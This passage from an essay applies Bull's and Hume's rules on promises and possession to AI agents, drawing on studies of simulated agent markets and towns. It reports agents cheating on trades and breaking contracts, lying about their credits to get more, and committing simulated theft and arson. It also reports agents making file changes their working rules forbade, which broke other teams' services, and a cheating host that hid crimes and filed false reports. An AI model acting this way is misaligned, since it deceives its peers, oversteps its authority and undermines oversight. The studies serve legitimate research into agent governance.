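Two studies from 2026 compared ways of getting language models to keep faith with one another. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used six models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. They compared single encounters with four arrangements:

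- Repetition: the same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round.
- Reputation: players changed partners every round and could see a new partner's recent conduct.
- Mediation: players could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance.
- Contracts: players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The players proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

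In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a marketplace. Eighteen instances of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each needed unit it consumed. It could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight arrangements. After round 50, they added 4 programs that always cheated, then 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150.

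The first column of results below is scaled so that universal cheating is 0 and universal cooperation is 1. The second shows the average points an honest agent scored over the whole run.

| Arrangement | Tewolde and colleagues | Ng and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.07 | 1,209 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | in every run |
| Reputation | 0.23 to 0.32 | 1,105 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1,556 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1,130 |
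| Choice of trading partners | – | 1,352 |
| Regulator with automatic fines | – | 1,288 |
| Court | – | 852 |
| Private sanctions | – | 685 |

In single encounters, the newer models cheated almost every time. In the marketplace, trade survived without any added arrangement, even when nearly half the traders were planted cheats. This was probably because agents there met the same neighbours again, remembered how each had behaved, and could not change names. The calculation above predicts that promises can hold under these conditions.

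Models don't simply follow the calculation. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, the threshold is again 0.5, so at a continuation probability of 0.8, repetition and reputation should be equally able to sustain cooperation, but reputation did much worse. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Reputation also worked slightly better when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory implies.

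Contracts ranked first in *CoopEval* but did worse than no added mechanism in the marketplace, probably because the two designs differed so much. In *CoopEval* the players voted on one contract per game and nearly always accepted the winner. In the marketplace agents could trade without a contract, and to make one they had to propose, review and sign it. They completed 2,717 trades when contracts were available, compared with 12,563 when nothing was added. They also broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. The penalty was 6 points regardless of the delivery's size, so an agent could still gain by breaking a contract for a large delivery.

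The mediator in the marketplace was free and took one step to use. If both sides used it, it carried out the exchange, so neither could cheat. Agents sent 58 per cent of their trades through it, and nobody cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen think the mediator's availability alone discouraged cheating. Refusing a free mediator may also have been a warning sign.

They attribute the poor results of the court and of private sanctions to agents' reluctance to use them. An agent lost 1 point for filing a complaint and was fined 2 if the complaint was invalid. To take 3 points from a cheat, it had to give up one of its own, so most agents left the job to others. Reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because a court that nobody uses shouldn't reduce what honest agents earn. In the first 50 rounds, before any planted cheats arrived, honest agents earned 206 points with a court and 189 with sanctions,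 but 318 with neither.

Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small differences mean little. When they replaced the simple cheats with language models told to sabotage the market, the first version raised honest agents' earnings by 14 per cent, and the most harmful version lowered them by 13 per cent. Chance could account for much of either figure, and of the mediator's 15 per cent lead over letting agents choose their partners. Chance is much less likely to explain why the mediator's result was more than double that of private sanctions.

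### What agents still have to promise

The rule that agreements must be kept rests on people's dependence on others. An agent depends on others less than a person does, because it can copy itself instead of hiring help. But copying itself won't give Moran's agent any oak, or access to Hale's customer records. Agents still depend on others wherever their principals control different things and one side has to do its part first.

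A breach occurs when the deployed agent or its principal fails to do what the agent agreed to within its apparent authority. Manipulation by the other party excuses the failure, but new instructions or a new model do not. This definition favours whoever has the better negotiator, so it would have put the people represented by Haiku at a disadvantage. It also covers agreements that should not be kept, such as a cartel's.

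If nobody expected agents to keep agreements, agents could make only immediate exchanges. They couldn't buy on credit, order goods for Friday or reserve computing time for next week. Their principals could still write such contracts themselves and rely on the courts to enforce them, but then the agents would save them little work.

System design can replace more of the rule on keeping agreements than of the rule on force. Escrow and mediators already turn many promises into simultaneous exchanges, and a deposit can cover part of what remains. These tools work best when a machine can check whether each side has performed. But suppose Hale's agent shows Moran's agent a list of customers to plan a joint delivery between the two firms, and Moran's agent promises to delete the list afterwards. Moran's agent could delete one copy in full view and keep another, and an escrow service could not detect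 it.

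## Stability of possession: what agents hold and why they might respect it

Bull's third rule requires that holders can generally count on keeping what they hold, whether or not they own it. It covers losses like the one Hale would suffer if Moran's agent emptied his bank account and left him unable to pay for timber. If the agent instead kept a secret copy of Hale's customer list, it would break a promise, but Hale would still have the list.

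### Possession, property and jurisdiction

Possession here means settled control, where someone has a thing and others leave it with them. Property is a legal right that survives the loss of control. If a thief takes a woman's bicycle, he possesses it, but she still owns it and can ask a court to order its return. Jurisdiction is the authority to decide within a domain. The French government doesn't own the bakeries in Lyon, but it sets the taxes they pay, and the German government accepts that it has no say in those taxes. Among states, Bull's third rule mostly means respecting each other's jurisdiction.

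One purchase can involve possession, property and jurisdiction. Suppose Hale's agent trades on a marketplace. The agent controls the password to Hale's account, Hale owns the money in it, and the marketplace decides what anyone may sell there. A stranger's agent that guessed the password and spent the money would interfere with both the agent's possession and Hale's property. If it instead altered the marketplace's list of permitted goods, it would interfere with the marketplace's jurisdiction, even if nobody lost any money.

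The rule on possession also overlaps with the rule on force. Hume could separate theft from injury because a thief can use the coat he steals, but an attacker can't use the arm he injures. An agent that seizes another agent's account can use it and also stops the victim from acting, so it breaks both rules. An agent that spends another's budget breaks only the rule on possession, as long as the victim can still act.

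### What agents hold for their principals

An agent at work may control any of these:

- files, such as a price list or part of a program's code
- credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems
- accounts with marketplaces, banks and email services
- a computing budget, which limits how much processing it can use
- a wallet or a payment card
- the tasks that its principal has assigned to it

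Agents can possess tasks in much the same way. If two of Moran's agents both think that booking the lorry is their job, each will book one.

Agents normally hold all of this for their principals, just as clerks in a tax office hold files they don't own. The office would soon stop working if clerks kept taking each other's files. The rule therefore protects a clerk's hold on a file against other clerks, but not against the head of the office, who can reassign it. Likewise, Hale can take back its agent's password or cut the agent's budget without breaking any rule of possession.

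### Whether an AI system can own anything

AI systems cannot own property under the current law of England or the United States, because only legal persons, such as people and companies, can. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to English law, describes legal personality in *AI and the Law* (2025) as a bundle of rights and obligations that commonly includes the ability to own property. It notes that AI systems don't have legal personality. Legal systems could grant it to them, as they already have to temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

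AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted four American states that had banned legal personhood for AI by September: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Utah Legislature (2024), for example, forbade any government body to grant or recognise it. These laws had little immediate effect because AI systems had no personhood rights. They mainly stop judges from recognising any in future.

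An Ohio bill, not yet law by then, would go further. It would prohibit AI systems from owning property, among other things, according to Strohacker (2025) in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. Under the text of *Ohio House Bill 469*, an AI system also could not be a legal entity capable of "controlling" property, including financial accounts. A purchasing agent does control a financial account, so a court would presumably have to treat that control as its principal's.

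The best-known American ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), concerns copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, listing his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the court upheld the refusal. One of its reasons was that a copyright belongs to the author from the moment the work exists, so something that can't own property can't be an author. The court wrote that "machines do not have property" but did not argue for this assumption. It also declined to treat the ability to own property as essential to authorship, because married women in the nineteenth century could be authors when the law forbade them to own copyrights. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, so the ruling stands. Because it interprets one statute, it is only indirect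 evidence about what machines can own in general.

The UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* allows a digital thing to be property in England and Wales even if it is neither a physical object nor a legally enforceable claim such as a debt. A digital token in an agent's wallet can therefore be property, and its owner is normally the principal.

Roman law had a comparable arrangement. A slave could own nothing, but many slaves ran businesses with a fund that legally belonged to the master. Outsiders traded with the slave, and if a deal went wrong, they could usually claim from the master up to the value of the fund. So people without property rights can still take part in commerce, provided everyone knows whose money they are handling.

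This is harder to know with the "sovereign" agents that run on sealed hardware. A court might decide that the person who deployed such an agent owns the tokens in its wallet, but only the agent has the keys, so the agent would possess the tokens and their owner couldn't spend them. AI Frontiers points out that the four states' laws also leave open whether agents could run a company. A company is a legal person and can own whatever its agents control.

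### What is scarce for an agent

Hume's two conditions for rules of property are some selfishness and some scarcity. Agents can meet the first without being selfish themselves if they work for principals who want different things. The second holds for only some of what agents handle.

English law has a test much like Hume's. The Law Commission calls a thing "rivalrous" if one person's use of it necessarily interferes with equivalent use by others at the same time. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that, in the Commission's view, information, digital files and email accounts failed this test.

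Money is clearly rivalrous, and so is computing time, since an hour on a processor can't serve two agents that each need the whole processor. Human attention is rivalrous too. If Hale's manager can check twenty purchases a day, an agent that sends her twenty trivial ones leaves her no time for other agents' purchases. By contrast, a hundred agents can each have a copy of the same price list, so a rule about whose list it is would serve no purpose.

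Credentials are harder to classify as possessions. Copying a password takes nothing away from the agent that holds it, but the password may give access to an account with money in it. Email accounts also show that a rule for agents has to cover more than English property law does. Two agents can read the same account at the same time, but either can lock the other out by changing the password.

A file that many agents edit is rivalrous even though anyone can copy it, because there is only one official version. Programmers usually deal with this by giving everyone a separate copy to work on and merging the changes later. Copies are abundant, so it hardly matters who possesses which one, but somebody needs the authority to decide which changes go into the official version.

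Hale's customer list is different again. Copying it leaves Hale with the list, but part of its value was that Moran didn't have it. A promise of confidentiality deals with this loss better than a rule of possession would, because nobody can return a secret once they have learned it.

Agents need a rule of possession for money, reserved computing time, a reviewer's attention, control of accounts, official versions of files and assigned tasks. They do not need one for anything that every agent can copy without making the other copies less useful.

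### The hawk-dove game

Suppose one agent holds an hour of computing time, another wants it, and no authority will intervene. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price studied contests like this in 1973 to explain why animals so seldom fight to the death. In their game, which biologists now call hawk-dove, each side chooses to play hawk, which means fighting until it wins or loses, or dove, which means giving way to a hawk. Let the prize be worth *V* = 4 points and let losing a fight cost *C* = 10. One side's payoffs are:

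| | The other plays hawk | The other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Play hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Play dove | 0 | 2 |

Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, which averages −3. Two doves share the prize.

If agents play hawk a fraction *p* of the time, a hawk can expect −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 7*p*, points and a dove can expect 2 − 2*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.4. Hawks do better and become more common when *p* is lower, and doves do when it is higher, so the population settles at 40 per cent hawk. Agents then average 1.2 points, compared with 2 if they always shared. The difference of 0.8 comes from fights, which break out in 16 per cent of contests and destroy 10 points between the two agents.

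Now suppose the agents follow a convention that the holder keeps the prize. An agent plays hawk if it already has the thing and dove if it doesn't. If each agent is the holder half the time, it gets 4 in half its contests and 0 in the rest. That averages 2, and nobody ever fights. An agent that departs from the convention does worse:

- One that always plays hawk gets 4 when it is the holder, but as a challenger it meets a holder that fights back, and averages −3. Overall it gets 0.5.
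- One that always plays dove gets 0 as a challenger. As the holder it shares the prize with a challenger that would have given way, and gets 2. Overall it gets 1.

Agents could have a reason to respect possession even without a law of property or a belief that taking things is wrong. If the others follow a convention of respecting possession, an agent gains nothing by breaking it alone, just as an agent in Ashery and colleagues' naming game gained nothing by picking a different letter from the rest.

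The game can't explain why the holder should win. If everyone followed the opposite convention, that the newcomer takes the prize, they would also average 2 and never fight. But they would hold each thing only until the next agent arrived, so nobody could rely on finishing a three-day computation. Bull's reason for the rule, that people need to count on keeping things, therefore has to come from outside the game.

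Both sides also have to agree on who the holder is. In 1978 the zoologist Nick Davies reported that male speckled wood butterflies almost always gave way to the male already sitting in a patch of sunlight. When he got two males to occupy the same patch without noticing each other, their contest lasted about ten times as long. Later researchers have questioned whether the butterflies follow a convention, but agents will have the same difficulty. If an agent copies itself, both copies have a record of reserving the same processor.

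### When losing is cheap

If losing a fight takes away 2 points instead of 10, as when an operator restores a beaten agent from a backup, two hawks average (4 − 2)/2, or 1 point each. Against agents that keep to the convention, an agent that always fights gets 4 as the holder and 1 as a challenger, for an average of 2.5. Agents that keep to the convention average only 2 against each other. Fighting therefore spreads until all agents always fight and average 1, half of what they averaged under the convention. In general, the convention survives only if the loss from a defeat is larger than the value of the prize.

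Backups make an attack on an agent less harmful, but they also make it more tempting to take what another agent holds. A human burglar risks prison or injury, while an agent that its owner can restart in a minute risks very little and may not fear being switched off.

However, this counts only the agents' own losses, and most of the losses fall on their principals. If Hale's agent loses a fight and is offline for an hour, Hale may miss an auction. If Hale loses 3 points as a result and the agent loses 2, the total loss is 5, which is more than the prize, so the convention holds again. But this works only if the agent takes Hale's loss into account, and an agent that was rewarded in training for finishing tasks may not.

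The game also leaves out third parties, such as a platform that could fine agents for fighting. When the loser of a fight loses 2 points, a challenger gains 1 point on average by fighting. A platform could therefore deter challengers with a fine of slightly more than 1 point if it detected every such fight, or slightly more than 2 points if it detected half of them. The fine would have to fall on someone who wants to avoid it. The game also assumes that the two sides are equally strong. A well-funded agent might expect to win nearly every time and so have less reason to respect anyone's possession.

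### Queues, auctions and permissions

"The holder keeps it" is only one way to decide who gets something scarce, and it says nothing about who should hold it first.

A queue gives a scarce resource to whoever asks first. This seems fair among people, who can stand in only one place at a time and take a while to get there. Agents can ask thousands of times a second and send copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues consider agents for well-resourced users that keep getting all the appointment slots, and suggest that the platform could respond with caps or priority queues. A cap has to apply to each principal, since a cap on each agent would encourage people to run more agents. A lottery would remove the advantage of speed, but it would also need a cap on tickets per principal.

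An auction gives an item to the highest bidder, which normally favours the rich. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes to avoid this by giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, access to data and high-priority slots for tasks. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Under his "envy test", an auction is fair if nobody would afterwards prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

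For example, Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits. A night of computing time is worth 70 credits to Ana and 40 to Ben, and a priority slot is worth 20 to Ana and 60 to Ben. Their agents bid these amounts, and each winner pays the other's bid. Ana gets the computing time for 40 and keeps 60 credits, so her share is worth 130 to her. Ben gets the slot for 20 and keeps 80 credits, so his share is worth 140 to him. Neither would swap, because each values the other's share at only 100.

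*Virtual Agent Economies* acknowledges that equal money may not produce fair results. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more done with the same computing time, and people who have no agent, or don't want one in the market, are left out. The difference in capability is probably a serious problem, given how much better Opus bargained than Haiku in Project Deal.

Queues and auctions depend on a rule of possession, so they can't replace it. A place in a queue is useless if others can push in, and nobody needs to bid if they can take someone else's credits. Queues and auctions mostly settle who first holds a thing. Agents can then trade it, as Hume's rule of transfer by consent allows. In another example from the same paper, two users want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One user's agent gives way, the other agent pays it in the special currency, and the first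 agent spends the payment on something its user cares about more.

Permissions come closer to replacing the rule. If an operator lets only one agent write to a file, the others can't take it over even if they try. *Agent Contracts* (2026) applies this to budgets. The operator fixes the agent's resources before it starts, and if the agent splits its work into subtasks, their budgets can't add up to more than its own. An agent with €100 can't give three helpers €50 each. The paper also gives a reason to set limits in advance. Operators usually create an agent for one task and then discard it, so there may be no agent left to penalise afterwards.

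But somebody has to know beforehand what each agent will need and control everything the agents might take. One firm can often do both for its own agents, but Hale can't set permissions for Moran's agents.

### Agents that owned files

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested what agents do when permissions already determine who controls what. Two agents worked on a small set of program files. Each owned some of the files and had its own tasks and score. If an agent tried to change a file it didn't own, the platform blocked the change and named the owner. In each round, one agent needed a change to a file the other owned.

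A scripted reviewer was supposed to handle such requests but became unavailable after two practice tasks. The owner then often made the change for the other agent, which its permissions allowed but the working rules did not. This happened in about 29 per cent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 70 per cent with GPT-6-Luna. Neither agent got anything for helping, and the roles never switched during a run, so the owner couldn't expect a favour in return.

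Choudhury and colleagues then tried different instructions on GPT-6-Luna, with 20 runs for each. In new runs without extra instructions, owners made such changes in 86 per cent of tasks. Telling agents to send their requests only to the reviewer lowered the rate to 61 per cent. The agents obeyed, but owners saw the requests in a shared channel and volunteered. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required lowered the rate to zero. Owners still finished all their own work, but the agents that needed the changes failed every task that depended on them, because the reviewer never came back.

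Owners also helped less when they had fewer turns. They normally had 15 for each task. With 8 they helped in 43 per cent of tasks, and with 4 they never did. Four turns were usually enough to help, because owners did so in 87 per cent of tasks when the researchers told them to help if possible. As Hume might have expected, agents helped when they had plenty of turns to spare and kept to their own tasks when they didn't.

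The experiment shows why possession and jurisdiction need separate rules. Owners had secure control of their files, but this didn't give them the authority or the knowledge to decide for the other teams whose services depended on those files. In some tasks, the obvious change would break an absent team's service. In the runs without extra instructions, about 45 per cent of owners' changes on these tasks did break it, although a safe alternative always existed.

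It is weaker evidence that agents would respect one another's possessions, because the platform made taking them impossible. The successful instruction was also easy to follow, since the owner gave up nothing by following it. A rule of possession is harder to follow because it requires an agent to leave alone something it needs for its own task. Instances of the older models seldom did so in the turf war, where nothing prevented them from taking what they needed.

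### Where agents need the rule

Agents need a rule of possession for scarce things that more than one principal wants. These make up a smaller share of what agents handle than of what people handle, because so much of agents' material is easy to copy, but they include nearly everything agents need in order to act.

An agent breaks the rule if, without authority, it uses up something scarce that another agent holds, takes control of it, or shuts the holder out. Changing the official version of a file that someone else controls therefore breaks the rule. Reading or copying a file doesn't, though it may break a promise or a privacy law. A principal can take something back from its own agent without breaking the rule. This definition favours whoever claims a resource first, which among agents often means whoever has the fastest connection.

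If nobody expected to keep anything, agents would reserve more computing time than they needed, spend their budgets at once and change the password on every account they shared. Principals would respond by giving them very little to hold. An agent could still answer questions and compare prices, but it couldn't save up for a large purchase or carry out work that takes several days.

Design can enforce this rule more fully than it can enforce the rules on force and agreements. Within one firm, permissions and fixed budgets can make most breaches impossible, and a marketplace can do the same for the accounts and credits it manages. Permissions and budgets are less effective at protecting a reviewer's attention, because any agent allowed to ask for approval can use it up. A ticket seller can easily stop an agent from taking a seat another has reserved, but it can't easily tell whether an agent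 with forty reservations means to buy any of the seats.

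## What makes the rules hold: evidence from simulated societies of agents

A ticket seller can forbid agents to reserve seats they don't mean to buy, but the ban achieves nothing if agents ignore it. Bull wrote that rules by themselves are "mere intellectual constructs", which matter in social life only if they are effective. In his view, a rule can be effective even if some people break it, as long as people obey it to some degree and those who break it still have to take it into account, as a speeding driver does when he slows down near a police car.

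Making a rule effective takes work, and Bull divided the work into eight functions. For a marketplace's ban on spending other agents' credits, they would be:

1. Making the rule. Somebody, such as the marketplace's owner, has to adopt it.
2. Communicating it. Agents need to find the ban in their instructions or in the marketplace's terms.
3. Administering it. Somebody has to do the routine work that the ban requires, such as keeping a register of who holds which credits.
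4. Interpreting it. Somebody has to settle whether an agent that used a shared password has broken the ban.
5. Enforcing it. A breach has to cost something. Bull included mild costs, such as other members' refusal to keep the rule towards someone who has broken it.
6. Legitimising it. The members have to accept the ban as valid.
7. Adapting it. There has to be a way to change the ban when, say, the marketplace introduces joint accounts.
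8. Protecting it. Somebody has to watch for wider changes that would undermine the ban, such as one trader growing so powerful that nobody dares to complain about it.

Inside a country, the government does most of this. Bull thought states have to do it for one another, through institutions such as diplomacy, international law and the balance of power. Researchers can use simulated agents to approximate what happens when a society loses one of these functions, an experiment historians can't run. Most of the simulations so far concern enforcement.

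### A town where nobody enforced the rules

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Artificial Leviathan*, named after Hobbes's book. Their agents could farm, trade or rob, and a weak agent could submit to a stronger one. The agents robbed one another freely at first, then accepted one agent as their ruler and became mostly peaceful. This is only limited support for Hobbes, because the researchers had built the option of submitting into the simulation to test his theory.

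*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran ten agents for 15 days in a simulated town with no ruler. The agents could visit more than 40 places and had more than 120 tools, which let them send messages, publish blog posts, propose laws, vote, and punch one another. Their energy fell constantly, and an agent whose energy reached zero died. Recharging cost one credit. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant.

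The researchers made five versions of the town. In four of them a single model ran all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents.

Akkil and colleagues list bans on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. They put the bans on violence and theft in every agent's instructions and repeated them in the descriptions of the tools for those crimes, where they also banned arson. The text they reproduce doesn't spell out the bans on deception and hoarding, and the five articles of the town's constitution mentioned none of the crimes. Even the clear bans came with mixed signals. The instructions listed punching among the ways to gain Influence, but added that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description called arson "an extreme criminal act" and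 told agents to use the tool only if "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

An agent could file a complaint at the police station, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who later studied the town's logs, found that complaints had no effect. The agents could still punish an offender, or remove it from the town, if 70 per cent of them voted to. In Bull's terms, the designers made the rules, communicated them imperfectly, and gave the agents a way to adapt them, but left the agents to organise enforcement themselves.

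| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok | 183 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The crime figures come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a summary by the company that built the town. The summary counts 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper counts 237, and neither source explains the difference. Verdict reported that the Gemini agents' crimes included 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts.

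The Claude agents passed twelve laws on their first day, including a tax on inaction and a requirement that public research claims be testable. They cast 332 votes over the whole run, 98 per cent of them in favour. The GPT-5-mini agents had proposals to vote on but never voted.

### Crime and survival

In two of the towns, less crime did not mean better survival. Everyone survived in the Gemini town, which had by far the most crime. The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but everyone was dead within a week.

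Hyland-Wood and colleagues take the logs as evidence that agents died from lack of energy, not from crime. Some died with unspent credits. Emergence AI likewise says that the GPT-5-mini agents failed to do what they needed to survive. Crime could still have caused deaths indirectly, because a thief took up to ten credits at once and agents could recharge only at home, and not while it was on fire. But none of the Gemini agents died, even though they set 111 fires.

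Agents in the Gemini town committed between four and five crimes each per day, on average, yet they wrote laws, visited nearly every building, and declared more relationships with one another than the agents of any other town. Bull expected people who constantly fear death or injury to have no energy left for anything else. The town leaves this claim intact because the claim assumes vulnerability, and these agents were barely vulnerable. A punch apparently never killed anyone, and a burning building reopened after four hours, so the agents were more like Lucas's tortoises than Hobbes's people without a government. The town does refute the cruder idea that a population must collapse when its members do things we would call violence.

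The GPT-5-mini town shows that keeping the rules isn't enough for a society to survive, and Bull never claimed it was. The agents lacked the aim of survival that Hart had assumed. Most people can be expected to eat when they are hungry, but these agents let their energy run out even though they had been told in their instructions that they would die at zero. This matters less for commercial agents, because their principals pay for the electricity that keeps them running.

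These results don't test Bull's claim directly, because all five towns had the same rules and differed only in the model. A direct test would vary whether agents could expect restraint from one another, in a town where a punch did lasting harm. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and saw the same broad outcome, but published figures from one run of each. Hyland-Wood and colleagues later ran three copies of a similar town under identical rules, and the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33. The exact figures in the table therefore deserve little weight.

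### Broken deals and false pleas

The towns also offer some evidence about whether agents keep agreements. Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. After checking votes and payments in all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. In the failed deals, the payment never arrived, the seller voted the other way, or somebody returned the money. Even an honest trade in which one side goes first would have failed for the same reason if agents didn't expect payment.

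The Claude town was free of crime but had the most confirmed lies. In nearly all of them, an agent told the others that it had no credits and would soon shut down, and asked each for one, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The count exaggerates the problem, because a lie told to five agents counts as five. The Claude agents also had 15 days to lie, whereas the Grok agents were dead after about four, so the daily rates of lying were similar.

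The automatic classifier for lies flagged nothing in the Claude town until the tenth day. A two-day test would have found no crime or deception there.

### Claude agents in the mixed town

The Claude agents committed three offences in the mixed town, after committing none in their own. Kade, whose role was to take risks that others avoided, committed all three. Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home twice and the town library twice. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Emergence AI goes further and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

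That may be right, but Kade's conduct looks more like a reprisal. It targeted only the agent that had harmed it, and it broke no other rule in more than 4,000 actions. Lovely, the other Claude agent, lived among the same neighbours and never committed a crime. Bull counted self-help such as reprisals as enforcement, and states and the Nuer rely on it because they have no police. Better neighbours would help an agent that copies those around it, but an agent that retaliates because complaining is useless needs an effective way to complain.

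The other large change was a fall in crime among Grok agents, from 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues think the more law-abiding majority restrained them. But the assignment of roles could explain much of the drop. Of the three agents that started the violence in the Grok town (Blackbox, Anchor and Flora), only Blackbox still ran on Grok in the mixed town, and it committed nine of the ten crimes by Grok agents there.

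Roles can't fully explain the differences in crime rates. An agent with Kade's role committed crimes in 3.6 per cent of its actions when Grok ran it, and in 0.07 per cent when Claude did. But the mixed town had only two or three agents per model, too few to show how much of the change came from the influence of the other agents around them.

### Prevention and punishment

Hyland-Wood and colleagues asked what would happen if somebody did enforce the rules. They couldn't get the software behind Emergence World, so they built a smaller version, CoordX World, and adjusted it in trial runs until Grok agents were violent there too. Ten agents lived in it for two or three simulated days and could punch, threaten or rob one another, or set fires. The main results come from 79 runs, all with one Grok model.

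All three researchers helped design the product they were testing, so they had an interest in its success. They fixed their predictions and plans before the main runs of each study, published them with the results, and reported every run. Several predictions failed, which is somewhat reassuring.

The product can record each action under the agent's digital signature and can check an action before it takes effect. Recording alone made no clear difference to crime. When the software blocked all four kinds of crime, agents committed none in eight runs, though they tried 124 times. In one of these runs, the town still collapsed because agents ran out of energy.

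In other runs the software allowed crime and punished it afterwards. A victim or witness had to report the crime, and if the report was proven, the offender paid a penalty at once. In one version, witnesses supplied the proof, and reports succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales solve the same crime, from 6.5 per cent for arson to 48.6 per cent for threats. In the other, the signed record made proof certain. Agents had to walk to the police station to report anything. These are the totals for five runs of each arrangement:

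| Arrangement | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment, with witnesses | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment, with a signed record | 260 | 9 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 |

The total number of crimes was higher with punishment, but one agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes, and the other nine committed fewer when they faced punishment. Few crimes were reported, so if punishment restrained the nine, it did so mainly as a threat. In the runs with a signed record, every agent's instructions stated that a reported crime would always be proven. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it.

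The researchers then let agents report crimes from anywhere. Agents reported about a third of crimes. With the signed record, 92 per cent of reports succeeded, compared with 42 per cent with witnesses. There were 118 crimes with the record and 154 with witnesses. Anchor committed 86 per cent of these crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Penalised agents typically committed their next crime one simulated hour after the penalty.

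Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that punishment can't replace prevention, and that findings about deterring humans may not apply to AI agents. The first conclusion is sound for this town, but the second is less convincing because threats were profitable. By the researchers' own rough calculation, threatening someone gained an agent 80 points of Influence, which raised its wages, and a proven report lost it 210. With a third of crimes reported and proof certain, the expected penalty was about 69 points, so a calculating human would have carried on too. To make threats unprofitable, agents would have had to report more than 38 per cent of them with certain proof, or 78 per cent with witnesses.

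Anchor probably wouldn't have stopped even then. Whoever wrote its profile had instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontations. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report against it as more conflict, and so as progress. Punishing Anchor meant punishing it for following instructions. The profile's writer could have changed its behaviour by deleting a line, which is a good argument for penalties that reach the principal.

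Other experiments suggest that some agents do respond to punishment. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite *Law in Silico* (2025), in which agents chose crime less often when they expected harsher sentences. They also cite a game about giving, in which punishing others, at a loss to the punisher, helped agents of one model keep cooperating.

Punishment also exposed the agents that reported crimes to retaliation, which prevention avoided. Offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them while reporting required a trip to the police station, and 32 once it didn't. Agents in Ng and Shen's marketplace had left complaints to others because they would lose a point for filing one, whereas an agent that reported Anchor could lose much more.

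Prevention also has drawbacks. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure what honest agents lose when software refuses some of their actions. In one of the runs that allowed a small quota of each crime, the agents used up their threats and moved on to punching. Refusal also did not change what the agents were inclined to do. Anchor kept attempting the blocked actions, and would presumably have succeeded on any platform without the same checks.

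### A host that cheats

In these studies, one honest program checked every action. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations, and the organisation that owned Anchor hosted the platform. While the host was honest, its software refused all 69 attempted crimes across five runs.

The researchers then made the host cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from the log, and regularly filed false reports against the other organisations' agents. Anchor committed 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints agents filed, but it upheld all 55 of its own false reports, each of which penalised an innocent agent.

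The host had taken over three of Bull's functions by administering, interpreting and enforcing the rules. Nobody protected the rules from the host, though the agents might have. They complained more on the second day than on the first, even though no complaint had succeeded, but nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents. They might have revolted eventually, since two days is little time to organise.

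The alternative arrangement had no host. An agent's action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own approved it. The same cheating then produced no crimes and no false convictions. This follows from the design, as the researchers say, because the cheating organisation never judged its own agents.

However, the design gives every organisation a veto. A dishonest organisation could refuse its rivals' honest purchases, or deny having seen a crime against them. The study didn't test this, because the cheating organisation always applied the rules fairly to the other two. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can likewise block action against itself or a friend, and several have done so.

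### False reports as a weapon

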